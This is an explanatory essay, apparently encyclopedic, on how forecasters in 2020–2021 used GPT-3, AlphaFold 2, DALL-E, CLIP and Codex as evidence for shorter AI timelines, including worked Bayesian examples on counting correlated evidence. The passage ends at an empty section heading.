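# AlphaFold 2, DALL-E, CLIP and Codex as evidence for shorter AI timelines, 2020–2021

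## GPT-3, the scaling hypothesis and the four later results

An AI timeline is a forecast of when advanced artificial intelligence will exist, usually given as a probability by a certain year, such as a 50 percent chance by 2050. Some forecasts are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that humans can do, though definitions vary. Others are for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The two dates can differ because a general system might cost so much to run that it changes little for years, and a collection of narrower systems might transform the economy without any of them being general.

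In 2020 and 2021, some forecasters shortened their AI timelines. They cited GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, and some also cited four results from the following fifteen months, AlphaFold 2, DALL-E, CLIP and Codex. The evidence those four could add depends on what GPT-3 had already shown.

### Predicting the next token

Given a stretch of text, GPT-3 assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a symbol from a fixed vocabulary, in GPT-3's case usually a word or a piece of one. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

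The network that computes the probabilities is a transformer, the design behind most later large models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. Each layer revises these lists by mixing in information from earlier positions, and it computes from the content how much weight each earlier position gets. This weighting is called attention. After "The dogs that chased the cat", attention can put the weight on "dogs" and so favour "were" over "was", even though "cat" is closer. The same procedure works on images and computer programs once they are split into tokens, and DALL-E and Codex later used it this way.

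Training sets the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The training program feeds in a passage, compares the network's probabilities with the actual next token, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The correct next token is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data. Pretraining is this process applied to a large, general dataset, before anyone uses the model for a particular task or adapts it to one.

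Until 2020, a second stage called fine-tuning normally followed, in which researchers trained the model further on thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of labelled examples of a single task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested how well a model could perform without this stage. The researchers left the model's parameters unchanged and put the task into the input text. In zero-shot use, the input contains only an instruction. In few-shot use, it also contains some worked examples, typically 10 to 100. For translation, these could be English sentences with their French translations, followed by an English sentence for the model to translate. The model's continuation of the text is its answer. People also use "zero-shot" more broadly to mean doing any task without training on labelled examples of it, as OpenAI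 later did for images.

The model may learn from the worked examples, or they may only help it recognize a task it already saw in pretraining. Brown and colleagues left this open but suspected that the answer varies by task, because the ability to translate must come from pretraining, while unscrambling the letters of a word looks more like something the model learns on the spot.

### Scaling laws

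A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's error, its size, and the amount of data and computation used to train it. For language models, the error is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported on transformers of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters. When neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, the loss L followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

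L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a reduction of about 5 percent. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. The loss falls slowly but steadily, following a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Kaplan and colleagues found the same form for the amount of data and for computation, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. The proportions of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly mattered within a wide range.

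A pure power law cannot hold forever, because the loss would approach zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues said that the curve must eventually flatten, though they had seen no sign of it yet. Later researchers usually add a constant to the formula for the lowest loss possible; *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) presents both forms. The slope can also differ between experimental settings, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, classes a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. Anyone who extended the line far beyond the measured models in early 2020 therefore could not be sure that it would hold.

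### GPT-3

GPT-3 was a test of that bet. It has almost the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. Brown and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia. Training took about 3.14 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which would take ten years on a machine doing a million billion operations per second. They also trained seven smaller versions, from 125 million parameters upwards, to see the effect of size alone.

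The line held. Over a further two orders of magnitude of computation the loss departed only slightly from the power law, if at all.

Loss is abstract, though, and scores on particular tasks drew more attention. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the model had to answer without looking anything up, GPT-3 got 64.3 percent right zero-shot and 71.2 percent few-shot. The best fine-tuned model under the same restriction got 60.5 percent. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4 percent few-shot, and the previous record was 68.0 percent. In another experiment, about 80 people read short news articles, some by journalists and some by GPT-3, and judged which were which. They were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A similar group was right 86 percent of the time when a deliberately bad model replaced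 GPT-3.

GPT-3's oddest results were in arithmetic. With worked examples in the input, it added two-digit numbers without error and got 80.2 percent of three-digit additions right. The next smaller version, with 13 billion parameters, managed two-digit addition about half the time and three-digit addition less than 10 percent of the time. Accuracy at addition jumped between the two models even though the loss improved smoothly. GPT-3 is unlikely to have memorised the sums, since a search of its training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test.

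GPT-3 also failed at many tasks. It got five-digit addition and subtraction right about one time in ten, and did little better than chance at telling whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. No version could reliably spell a word backwards. Fine-tuned models stayed well ahead on several benchmarks, including Natural Questions, a harder set of factual questions, where a fine-tuned model scored 36.6 percent and GPT-3 scored 29.9. A bug had also left some test material in the training data. Brown and colleagues rescored the benchmarks without the overlapping items, found little change in most cases, and marked or withheld the results they did not trust.

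"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, says that pure next-token prediction will probably run into limits, partly because a model trained only on text lacks contact with the rest of the world. It names images as one thing to add, so a careful reader in May 2020 had some warning of what OpenAI might try next.

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a workshop on GPT-3. Participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data, and several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

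### The scaling hypothesis

The boldest reading of GPT-3 came from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020), whose *The Scaling Hypothesis* described intelligence as "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" at a scale then out of reach. The strong form of the hypothesis holds that once researchers find one design that scales, such as attention, they can train ever larger networks on ever more varied data. More sophisticated behaviour then appears because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data at once.

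Gwern argues that predicting text can lead to something like reasoning because the last small improvements in prediction require what people call intelligence. Early in training, a model learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words go together, and each step lowers the loss a lot. The remaining errors are rarer and harder to fix, such as getting wrong whether a character is alive or dead, or what happens to ice cream in a freezer. Each such error adds only a tiny fraction of a bit per character to the loss, but a model can eliminate it only by representing something about the world.

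Gwern had long found this argument hard to fault but also hard to believe. He thought the necessary text might not exist, or that a model might keep learning surface facts and never get any further. He had also expected the curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 changed his mind because it exceeded that size and the curves did not bend.

The scaling hypothesis matters for timelines because it would make the date of AGI easier to forecast. If AGI mainly needs more computation, a forecaster can estimate when that computation will become affordable, whereas nobody has a good way to forecast when someone will make several unknown discoveries. Gwern pointed out that GPT-3 was expensive by the standards of machine learning but cheap by those of governments or big science, which meant that much larger models were already affordable.

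GPT-3 supports the premises of this argument better than its conclusion. It showed that one trend in one kind of data continued for two more orders of magnitude. It did not show which abilities a model has at a given loss. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively which abilities would appear at GPT-3's scale, or who could do so for the next model. GPT-3 also did not show that other kinds of data behave like text, so a result outside language could in principle give a forecaster new evidence on that point.

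He also described a weaker form of the hypothesis, which he ascribed to DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory in London. In this version, AGI still needs the right algorithms, which researchers must invent piece by piece, and each piece then improves with scale. He thought OpenAI was betting on the strong form. He was an outsider to both companies, but the distinction is relevant here because DeepMind produced one of the four later results and OpenAI produced the other three.

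### The four later results

AlphaFold 2 is a specialised system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) announced it on the day the organisers of a biennial blind test of such predictions released their results. DALL-E produces images from captions, and OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) introduced it as a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, came out the same day as DALL-E, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts DALL-E for generating images from text*. OpenAI's *CLIP* likened the model's abilities to the zero-shot abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

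Codex, a GPT model trained on program code, was released in stages. AI Business' *OpenAI upgrades Codex machine learning assistant* (2021) dates the first announcement to June 2021. In August, OpenAI (2021) opened an improved version to outside developers. By then Codex was already running inside GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Codex, an API for translating natural language into code*. OpenAI withdrew these models in 2023 and has used the name Codex for different products since 2025.

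| Result | Laboratory | Domain | Kind of data | Announcement date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | DeepMind | Protein structure | About 170,000 known protein structures, plus protein sequences of unknown structure | 30 November 2020 |
| DALL-E | OpenAI | Generating images | Pairs of images and text | 5 January 2021 |
| CLIP | OpenAI | Classifying images | 400 million pairs of images and text | 5 January 2021 |
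| Codex | OpenAI | Programming | Billions of lines of public code | June 2021; improved version 10 August 2021 |

The dates overlap with a slow change of opinion about GPT-3. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern recalled that the paper's first readers were mostly disappointed, and that opinion improved over the following half year as people tried the model for themselves. That half year ended in late November 2020, the week AlphaFold 2's results were announced. A forecaster who shortened their timelines that winter may have found it hard to say which result was responsible.

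Suppose someone reads the GPT-3 paper in June 2020 and moves her median date for AGI from 2060 to 2045. By August 2021 she has seen all four later results. She already expected some of what they show, because she had accepted that larger models trained on more data keep getting better. How much further should she move her date?

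## How forecasters used these results in 2020 and 2021

People who took any of the four results as a reason to expect AGI sooner were relying on at least one of three claims.

The scaling claim is that more computation and data improve performance in other domains as they do in text. Anyone who accepts it can reason about images or proteins as Gwern reasoned about language, mainly by asking when the computation will become affordable.

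The generality claim is that one family of methods works in many domains with little redesign. It matters for timelines because researchers don't need to invent new methods for domains where existing ones work.

The pace claim is that AI progress is faster than people had expected. A forecaster can accept it without knowing why progress is faster. If results keep arriving years earlier than forecast, she has some reason to think her date for AGI is also too late.

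A result can support one claim without supporting the others. If a team beats every expectation with a system it designed for a single problem, that supports the pace claim but is little evidence for the scaling claim. A transformer that composes mediocre music shows that the same design works on another kind of data, even if it surprises nobody. Few forecasters said which claim they had in mind, so sorting their remarks by claim takes some interpretation.

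### AlphaFold 2 in the first week

On 30 November 2020, the day DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2's results, adamShimi (2020), in *[Linkpost] AlphaFold*, opened a discussion of them on LessWrong, an online forum where people worried about AI risk often debate timelines. He welcomed AlphaFold 2 because he saw it as a useful application of AI that "doesn't really improve capabilities". He thought GPT-3, unlike AlphaFold 2, directly increased the danger from advanced AI.

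In a one-sentence comment, a user called dxu agreed that the direct effect on risk was small, but called the result "another update in favor of shorter timelines", similar to AlphaGo and AlphaZero. AlphaGo was the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaZero was a successor that taught itself Go, chess and shogi. The user didn't give a date or say how large the update was.

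The comparison with AlphaGo best fits the claim about pace. Irpan (2020) recalled in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* that Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the leading Go programs, estimated that superhuman Go was about ten years away two years before AlphaGo achieved it. AlphaZero also fits the claim about generality, since one algorithm learned three games. dxu may have meant either claim or both.

Another user, James_Miller, argued that AlphaFold 2 might attract money and talent to AI and so bring AGI forward. On this argument the result would cause faster progress, whereas dxu took it as a sign of how fast progress already was. The causal argument would hold even if AlphaFold 2 revealed nothing about which methods work. It also applies to any well-publicised success, as adamShimi pointed out when he agreed with it. Most of the other comments were about biology. In one of the more sceptical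 ones, johnswentworth predicted that the result would make little difference to biology or medicine, but found it interesting as AI.

A week later, Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, covered the result in issue 226 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He called AlphaFold one of the purest examples of the power of function approximation, in which a network learns from examples how to get from an input (here a protein's sequence) to an output (its structure). He expected scientists to explore many fundamental questions by "dumping compute into a system" that learns to approximate a natural process. This is close to the scaling claim, but Clark said that a clever enough architecture is needed as well as enough computation. The strong and weak scaling hypotheses differ on whether researchers already have such an architecture.

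adamShimi and Clark agreed that AlphaFold 2 was impressive. They differed over whether it was an application of AI to one problem or an instance of a recipe that would work on many, and neither could settle this on the strength of an announcement. DeepMind had not yet published the paper that describes the system in detail.

### DALL-E and CLIP: the expected next step

Two months later, Gwern (2021), in *January 2021 News*, listed DALL-E and CLIP under the heading "Scaling up" and called them "further blessings of scale", his phrase for what networks gain from size and data. He was impressed by how much CLIP achieved with a simple training objective and 400 million examples. It matched the best image classifiers on many datasets without being trained on those datasets, made more human-like mistakes, and lost less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, yet took about as much compute to train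 as its rivals. OpenAI had released only the smallest version, and people were already finding uses that the paper did not mention, such as searching a collection for mislabelled pictures with the description "upside down". He wondered how much better the largest version would be.

In the same entry, Gwern also made the pace claim by counting days. When he wrote it, 8,478 days had passed since the publication of the LSTM (an older network design for sequences), 3,045 since AlexNet's breakthrough in image recognition, 1,330 since the transformer, 249 since GPT-3, and 27 since DALL-E and CLIP. He ended by mocking people who still thought nobody needed to worry about advanced AI for another 18,264 days, or fifty years. He gave no date or probability of his own.

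The day counts show how young the field's main methods were, but they are weak evidence of acceleration. The gaps in that list shrink from about fifteen years between the LSTM and AlexNet to about seven months between GPT-3 and DALL-E. However, a list of milestones tends to thin out towards the past even when progress is steady, because people have forgotten the old results that didn't matter and still remember recent ones that will turn out not to matter.

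DALL-E changed the mind of the blogger rhezab (2021), whom GPT-3 had not persuaded. In *On Dall-E*, he wrote that he used to complain that all OpenAI did was scale, and that he had expected larger models to still lack common-sense concepts and fail to generalize beyond their training data. After seeing DALL-E draw a daikon radish in a tutu walking a dog, he concluded that the secret to learning concepts might be an existing architecture with a lot of data and a well-chosen task, and that no special new structure was needed. This conclusion combines the scaling claim with the generality claim. He also remarked that DALL-E is in a sense just a big language model, trained on captions and images together.

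Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, posted the DALL-E announcement to LessWrong on the day it appeared. He thought it was cool but "not super surprising given GPT-3 and Image GPT". Image GPT, an OpenAI transformer from June 2020, generated pictures by predicting one pixel after another. Kokotajlo was more interested in what a bigger DALL-E would do, particularly how it would score on Raven's matrices, the visual pattern puzzles used in intelligence tests.

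Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who works on robotics, had made this point in August 2020, five months before DALL-E. He thought that people who looked only at GPT-3's text were "missing the main plot thread". OpenAI had already built MuseNet, a transformer that generates music, as well as Image GPT. Specialised systems beat both, but that didn't matter to Irpan, because a large transformer did well enough on very different kinds of data. He thought the obvious next step was to train one on text, images and sound together. His forecast therefore already included the claim about generality before any of the four results came out. DALL-E confirmed his published expectation, which is a reason to trust it somewhat more, but the result could not change his timeline as much as it would have changed rhezab's.

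The LessWrong discussion of DALL-E also raised a more basic doubt about whether images matter for AGI. One commenter asked how close OpenAI would get to AGI if it trained the same kind of model on audio, video and all other data on the internet. Another replied that text contains enough to capture intelligent thought. This commenter argued that neither sight nor hearing can be essential, because deafblind people are intellectually capable, and that a model learns far less from a megabyte of pixels than from a megabyte of text.

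This drew three objections. First, deafblind people still build a model of the physical world through touch, smell and balance. Second, intelligence also includes expressing what one has learned, and an AI trained only on text could hardly paint a picture or sing a song. Third, GPT-3 might already be close to using up the high-quality text that exists, in which case later models would need other media to have enough training data. Success with images changes the date of AGI very little if text alone is sufficient and plentiful, but if text is about to run short, it matters a good deal whether the methods work on other data.

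### One design across many fields

Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI at Tesla, made the clearest statement of the generality claim at the end of 2021, in *The ongoing consolidation in AI is incredible* (Karpathy, 2021). When he entered the field about ten years earlier, he wrote, vision, speech, language and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards) were separate subjects. Researchers in one could not read the papers of another, and many of the methods did not involve machine learning. Over the previous two years, he added, even the network designs had become nearly identical. A transformer takes about 200 lines of code to define, and it accepts a sequence of words, image patches, pieces of speech, or the states, actions and rewards of a game. In most areas it was either a strong baseline or the best system available.

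Karpathy had for some time described AI's separate fields as converging on the same tools. Dibia (2021), in *Recent Breakthroughs in AI (Karpathy, Johnson et al, Feb 2021)*, summarised a conversation in which Karpathy divided this history into three stages: separate fields used separate tools, then neural networks became the shared tool, and then the fields began moving towards transformers.

Others had expected the trend toward more general methods but were still surprised by its speed. The investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, who publish the annual *State of AI Report*, had predicted in 2020 that transformers would become more important. According to Scale AI, a training-data company that hosted a talk on the 2021 edition, Benaich called their spread from language to almost every other machine-learning task the most surprising outcome of the year.

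Karpathy drew no conclusion about AGI, and doing so would require a further inference. When fields share a design, an improvement in one can quickly help the others, which should speed up progress overall. But a shared design is still far from a single system that does everything. In 2021 a laboratory that wanted both an image classifier and a speech recognizer would normally have trained two networks, even if their code was almost the same.

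None of this depended on these four results in particular, and people did not usually cite them as a set. dxu wrote about AlphaFold 2 alone. Gwern discussed DALL-E and CLIP together because OpenAI had released them together. The closest thing to a joint treatment is Ruder's research review, *ML and NLP Research Highlights of 2021*, whose fifteen topics include image generation, machine learning for science and program synthesis. Ruder presented them as highlights of the year's research and did not use them to argue about timelines.

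### Soares's list of fallen barriers

In a 2021 reply to a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Nate Soares put the probability of AGI by 2070 at about 85 percent. Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI published an excerpt from the reply that November.

One of his reasons was that AI could now do basically all the things people had once named as beyond it. Fifteen years earlier, Soares wrote, everyone thought AGI was far off because AI could not do basic image recognition, play Go or the video game StarCraft well, solve Winograd schemas, or assist programmers. (A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can resolve only with common sense.) By 2021 the barriers that people could still name had become intangible, such as programming that is actually good. Soares thought that a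 system able to do those things well would be very close to AGI.

He gave other reasons for the same conclusion. He thought the gap between the AI of 1970 and that of 2021 was plausibly larger than the gap that remained. He had also tried to adjust his expectations until progress was faster than he expected about as often as it was slower, and he ended up expecting a lot of rapid progress. This version of the pace claim guards against overreacting to any one success, because the forecaster also has to count the disappointments.

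Only one item on the list, programmer assistance, matches any of the four results, and Soares did not mention Codex by name. Researchers had largely solved basic image recognition years before CLIP. Protein structure is not on the list. So the argument would have been nearly as strong in early 2020, and Codex could add only one item to it.

The systems that passed each barrier on the list still could not do most of what people do. That may mean AGI is close, as Soares concluded, but it may also mean that the tasks never required general intelligence and people had chosen poor tests. If Soares is right, a system that passes the next barrier, programming really well, should be able to do almost everything else soon afterwards, but if the tests were poor, it will be one more capable tool with surprising gaps.

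### Codex as a cause

The causal argument fits Codex better than the other three results, because AI researchers spend much of their time programming. Irpan made this argument before Codex existed, based on demonstrations in July 2020 in which GPT-3 turned descriptions of a web page into working code. He guessed that a version five times better could greatly speed up routine programming, though he expected people to keep doing system design and debugging.

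He then applied this to AI research itself. Researchers already had automated methods of searching for better network designs, and some people had suggested that these could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an increasing rate. Irpan had objected that a search covers only the options somebody has thought of and coded. In OpenAI's work on a robot hand that manipulates a Rubik's Cube, for example, people spent a long time deciding which features of the simulation to vary. A model that writes code would let researchers add an option as soon as they noticed it was missing, which would make automated search much more promising.

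An early user of Codex and Copilot argued on LessWrong that any forecast of AI progress should now account for the shorter feedback loop in which better models make programmers more productive, and those programmers build better models. He did not estimate the size of the effect. It could stay small for a long time, because research is also limited by other things, such as computing power.

### AlphaFold 2 and sudden progress

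Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, used AlphaFold 2 in a dispute mainly about how abruptly powerful AI would arrive. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that it would arrive fairly continuously. He expected that before anyone built an AI that could transform the world, someone would have built a slightly worse one that already had a very large effect. He expressed this as a prediction that world economic output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

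Christiano had asked people who disagreed for historical cases of a small technical advance producing a sudden leap. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky replied with a list that included nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo, the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and AlphaFold 2. He said the first AlphaFold had already shocked protein-folding researchers, and AlphaFold 2 then did far better than they expected even after that shock. He thought most of its components probably had precedents, and that the unusual part was that DeepMind knew how to combine them all.

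Yudkowsky also used AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2 to separate technical progress from its effects. Unlike its predecessor, AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining a protein's structure, so an improvement of the same general kind had crossed a threshold of usefulness. Yet neither version had changed the world much. Yudkowsky said that designing a vaccine already took only a day and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time.

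Whether advanced AI arrives suddenly or gradually bears only indirectly on when it arrives, since a forecaster could expect either in 2030 or in 2080. But if Yudkowsky is right, the lack of visible economic effects is not much evidence that advanced AI is far off, because those effects may stay small until very late.

His account of AlphaFold 2 also fits poorly with the scaling claim. He credited DeepMind's skill at combining many ideas and did not mention the amount of computation. In another discussion that month, he remarked that a new research group had not yet shown the ability to develop AI at the level of "even GPT-3, let alone AlphaFold 2". So he regarded AlphaFold 2 as the greater achievement, which makes sense if the hard part is engineering and invention. Like dxu, he treated it as a major advance, but of a different kind from the one Clark saw.

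### Forecasts with numbers

Nobody in these discussions said by how many years or percentage points AlphaFold 2, DALL-E, CLIP or Codex had changed their forecasts. People did give numbers for GPT-3. One reader of early GPT-3 demonstrations reported moving from a 50 percent chance of human-level AGI within 40 years to the same chance within 10. A machine-learning researcher later described how his own timelines had changed, giving a new range of dates after AlphaGo and another after GPT-2. He attributed the most recent change to repeated confirmations of scaling laws and the willingness to spend money on them.

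Another forecaster put probabilities on the next steps for AlphaFold 2 and Codex, though none of these was a forecast of AGI. He gave an 80 percent chance that someone would announce excellent predictions for proteins with several distinct parts by the end of 2023, 70 percent for groups of proteins bound together, and 20 percent for wide use of a Codex-like system in data analysis.

Irpan and Ajeya Cotra both published their earlier and revised probabilities. Cotra was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. In September 2020 she released a report estimating how much computation the human brain does, how much it would take to train a model of comparable size, and when someone could afford that training. Her August 2022 post, *two year update on my personal ai timelines*, described how her view had changed. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman,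 2022) reported that her median date for transformative AI had moved ten years earlier.

Changes in probability are easier to compare as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Cotra raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from about 15 percent to about 35 percent, so her odds rose from 0.15/0.85, or 0.18, to 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, a factor of about 3. She took this to mean that everything she had seen and thought of since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. The last column of the table gives the corresponding factors for her other date and for Irpan's.

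| Forecaster | Event | Earlier probability | Later probability | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan, 2015 to August 2020 | AGI by 2045 | 10% | 50% | 9 |
| Irpan, 2015 to August 2020 | AGI by 2070 | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Cotra, 2020 to August 2022 | TAI by 2036 | 15% | 35% | 3 |
| Cotra, 2020 to August 2022 | TAI by 2050 | 50% | 60% | 1.5 |

The factor depends heavily on the year chosen. Much of Irpan's factor of 9 also comes from correcting his 2015 forecast, which rose from 10 percent in 2045 to 50 percent in 2050, a shape he now found absurd. His other reasons were that he had underrated improvements in research tools, that models were learning from unlabelled data sooner than he expected, and that he now attributed 65 percent of progress to computation, up from 50. He called the exact size of the shift a gut feeling. He made this revision before the four results appeared.

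Cotra's update covers the period in which all four systems came out, but none of the headings for its seven reasons for shorter timelines names any of them. She listed the reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first four are mostly changes in how she thought about the problem. First, she lowered her bar for transformative AI. She had assumed that such a system would need to do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially in science, and now thought that automating most AI research would be enough. Second, she thought the system might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which would make it cheaper to train. Third, she gave more weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would suffice. Fourth, she allowed for investment growing as AI becomes profitable.

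Only the fifth reason is that scaling continued to work. In her 2020 model, she had already assigned an 80 percent chance that the methods of that year could produce a transformative system with a large but not astronomical amount of computation. Deep learning could have stalled over the next two years but kept improving. She had expected this, so it raised her confidence only modestly.

A rough calculation shows that the effect had to be modest. Suppose that TAI by 2036 was possible only if that assumption was correct, and that two years of progress had made her certain of it. Her 15 percent would then have risen to 15/0.8, or about 19 percent, which multiplies the odds by 1.3. The rest of the factor of 3 has to come from elsewhere. Her sixth reason was surprisingly fast progress on some benchmarks, and her seventh was that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation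 a dollar bought in 2020.

In a reply to a reader, Cotra mentioned Codex as a coding assistant that people did not seem very excited about. Language models had found less commercial use by then than she had expected, which moved her slightly toward longer timelines.

She also acknowledged that most of her friends and colleagues believed in short timelines. For two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, although she thought most economists and machine-learning researchers would have called them too short. But she also had a reason to change her forecast too little, because a large change would make her earlier one look worse. Much of the debate about the four results took place in this same community, on LessWrong and among people who read one another's posts, so several members changing their forecasts in the same direction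 is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views separately.

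## When several results count as separate evidence

How far a second AI result should shift a forecast depends on what the first already established. If both systems succeeded for the same reason, the second may add little, just as someone who reads the same news agency report in two newspapers learns hardly more than from one.

### Likelihood ratios and when they multiply

The likelihood ratio of an observation E for a hypothesis H is the probability of E if H is true, divided by the probability of E if H is false:

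LR(E) = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The vertical bar means "given". A forecaster who observes E multiplies her odds on H by this ratio. Suppose a result has probability 0.9 if TAI arrives by 2036 and 0.3 if it does not. The ratio is 3, the same factor by which Cotra's odds rose. Probabilities of 0.09 and 0.03 would give the same ratio. A result that was equally improbable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change her odds, however surprising it was.

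For two observations the rule is

LR(E1 and E2) = LR(E1) × P(E2 | H, E1) / P(E2 | not H, E1)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio of E2 for someone who already knew about E1. We can replace it with LR(E2), the ratio E2 would have had alone, and multiply the two ratios if E1 and E2 are conditionally independent both given H and given not H. Conditional independence given H means that, for someone who takes H as true, learning E1 does not change the probability of E2. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, include both conditions in their definition of independent evidence.

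Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the results are independent both when H is true and when H is false. Suppose two results each have probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.4 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 2. If H is true, they are independent, so both occur with probability 0.64. If H is false, they always occur together or not at all, so both occur with probability 0.4. The ratio for the pair is 0.64/0.4, or 1.6, which makes the pair weaker evidence than either result alone. Multiplying the separate ratios would have given 4. If both conditions fail, multiplying gives the right answer only if the errors in the numerator and denominator happen to cancel.

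In an example from Stegenga and Menon, two clues each support a hypothesis but together count against it. Half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla, and the murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60 percent are blond, 60 percent have type A blood, and 20 percent have both traits. Among the others, 40 percent have both traits and the rest have neither. Each clue alone is 1.5 times as likely if the murderer comes from La Jolla. The two together are only half as likely (0.2/0.4), so the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla falls from one half to one third.

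### Four successes with a common cause

Observations often fail to be conditionally independent because they have a common cause, a single fact that makes all of them likely. In the following example, the starting probability of 15 percent is Cotra's figure from 2020, but the other numbers are made up for illustration.

Let H be the hypothesis that TAI arrives by 2036, and let C be the claim that large networks trained on web-scale data master most data-rich domains. Suppose C has probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.4 if H is false. Several teams try such networks in new domains. Each team succeeds with probability 0.9 if C is true and 0.2 if C is false, since a team might still succeed if its problem was unusually easy or its engineers unusually good. Suppose also that the successes depend on H and on each other only through C. Someone who already knew whether C was true would then learn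 nothing about H from another success.

The probability of one success is

- if H is true: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76
- if H is false: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

The ratio is 0.76/0.48, or 1.58, which raises the probability of H from 15 to about 22 percent. For four successes, the probabilities are

- if H is true: 0.8 × 0.9⁴ + 0.2 × 0.2⁴ = 0.525
- if H is false: 0.4 × 0.9⁴ + 0.6 × 0.2⁴ = 0.263

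This ratio is 1.99, which raises the probability of H to about 26 percent. A forecaster who treated the four results as separate evidence would multiply four ratios of 1.58 to get 6.28, and would put the probability of H at 53 percent.

| Successes | Probability of C | Correct ratio for H | Probability of H | Probability of H if she multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 1 | 79% | 1.58 | 22% | 22% |
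| 2 | 95% | 1.89 | 25% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 1.97 | 26% | 41% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 1.99 | 26% | 53% |

The first success provides most of the evidence because it makes C much more probable, which in turn makes the later successes more probable. Before seeing any results, she gives any one team a 52 percent chance of success. After one success she gives the next team 76 percent. After three she gives the fourth team 89 percent, so she would learn little from a fourth success.

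The error from multiplying comes mainly from the case where H is false, meaning that TAI does not arrive by 2036. Treating the four successes as independent in that case gives a joint probability of 0.48⁴, or 0.05. The true probability is five times higher, because C still has a 40 percent chance of being true, and if it is, all four teams will probably succeed.

No number of successes can push the ratio above 2. To see why, let λ be the probability of all the observed successes if C is false, divided by their probability if C is true. The ratio for H is then

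(0.8 + 0.2λ) / (0.4 + 0.6λ)

With one success, λ is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. With four, it is 0.22⁴, or about 0.002. As λ approaches zero, the ratio approaches P(C | H) / P(C | not H), which is 0.8/0.4, or 2. The successes bear on H only through C, so the most they can do is make her certain of C. That would double her odds on H, so even a thousand successes would raise her probability of H only to 26 percent.

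This ceiling depends on how closely she thinks C is related to TAI, which none of the successes can settle. If C had probability 0.1 instead of 0.4 when H is false, the ceiling would be 8, and four successes would raise her probability for H to 58 percent. Two people can therefore agree about what the systems did but disagree about what it means for timelines. One may think that little else stands in the way of TAI once networks master data-rich domains, while the other may think that TAI also needs abilities for which little training data exists, such as running a research project for a year, and that C could easily be true for decades without TAI.

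The ceiling also no longer applies if a success affects H by another route, as in the causal argument about Codex. A forecaster who accepts that argument has to estimate that effect separately.

After one success, her estimate is 22 percent. A second success raises it to 25 percent, but a failure would have lowered it to 12 percent. The more confidently she expects success, the more she would learn from a failure than from another success, so it matters whether she would have heard about failures.

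### Ambiguous results and separate causes

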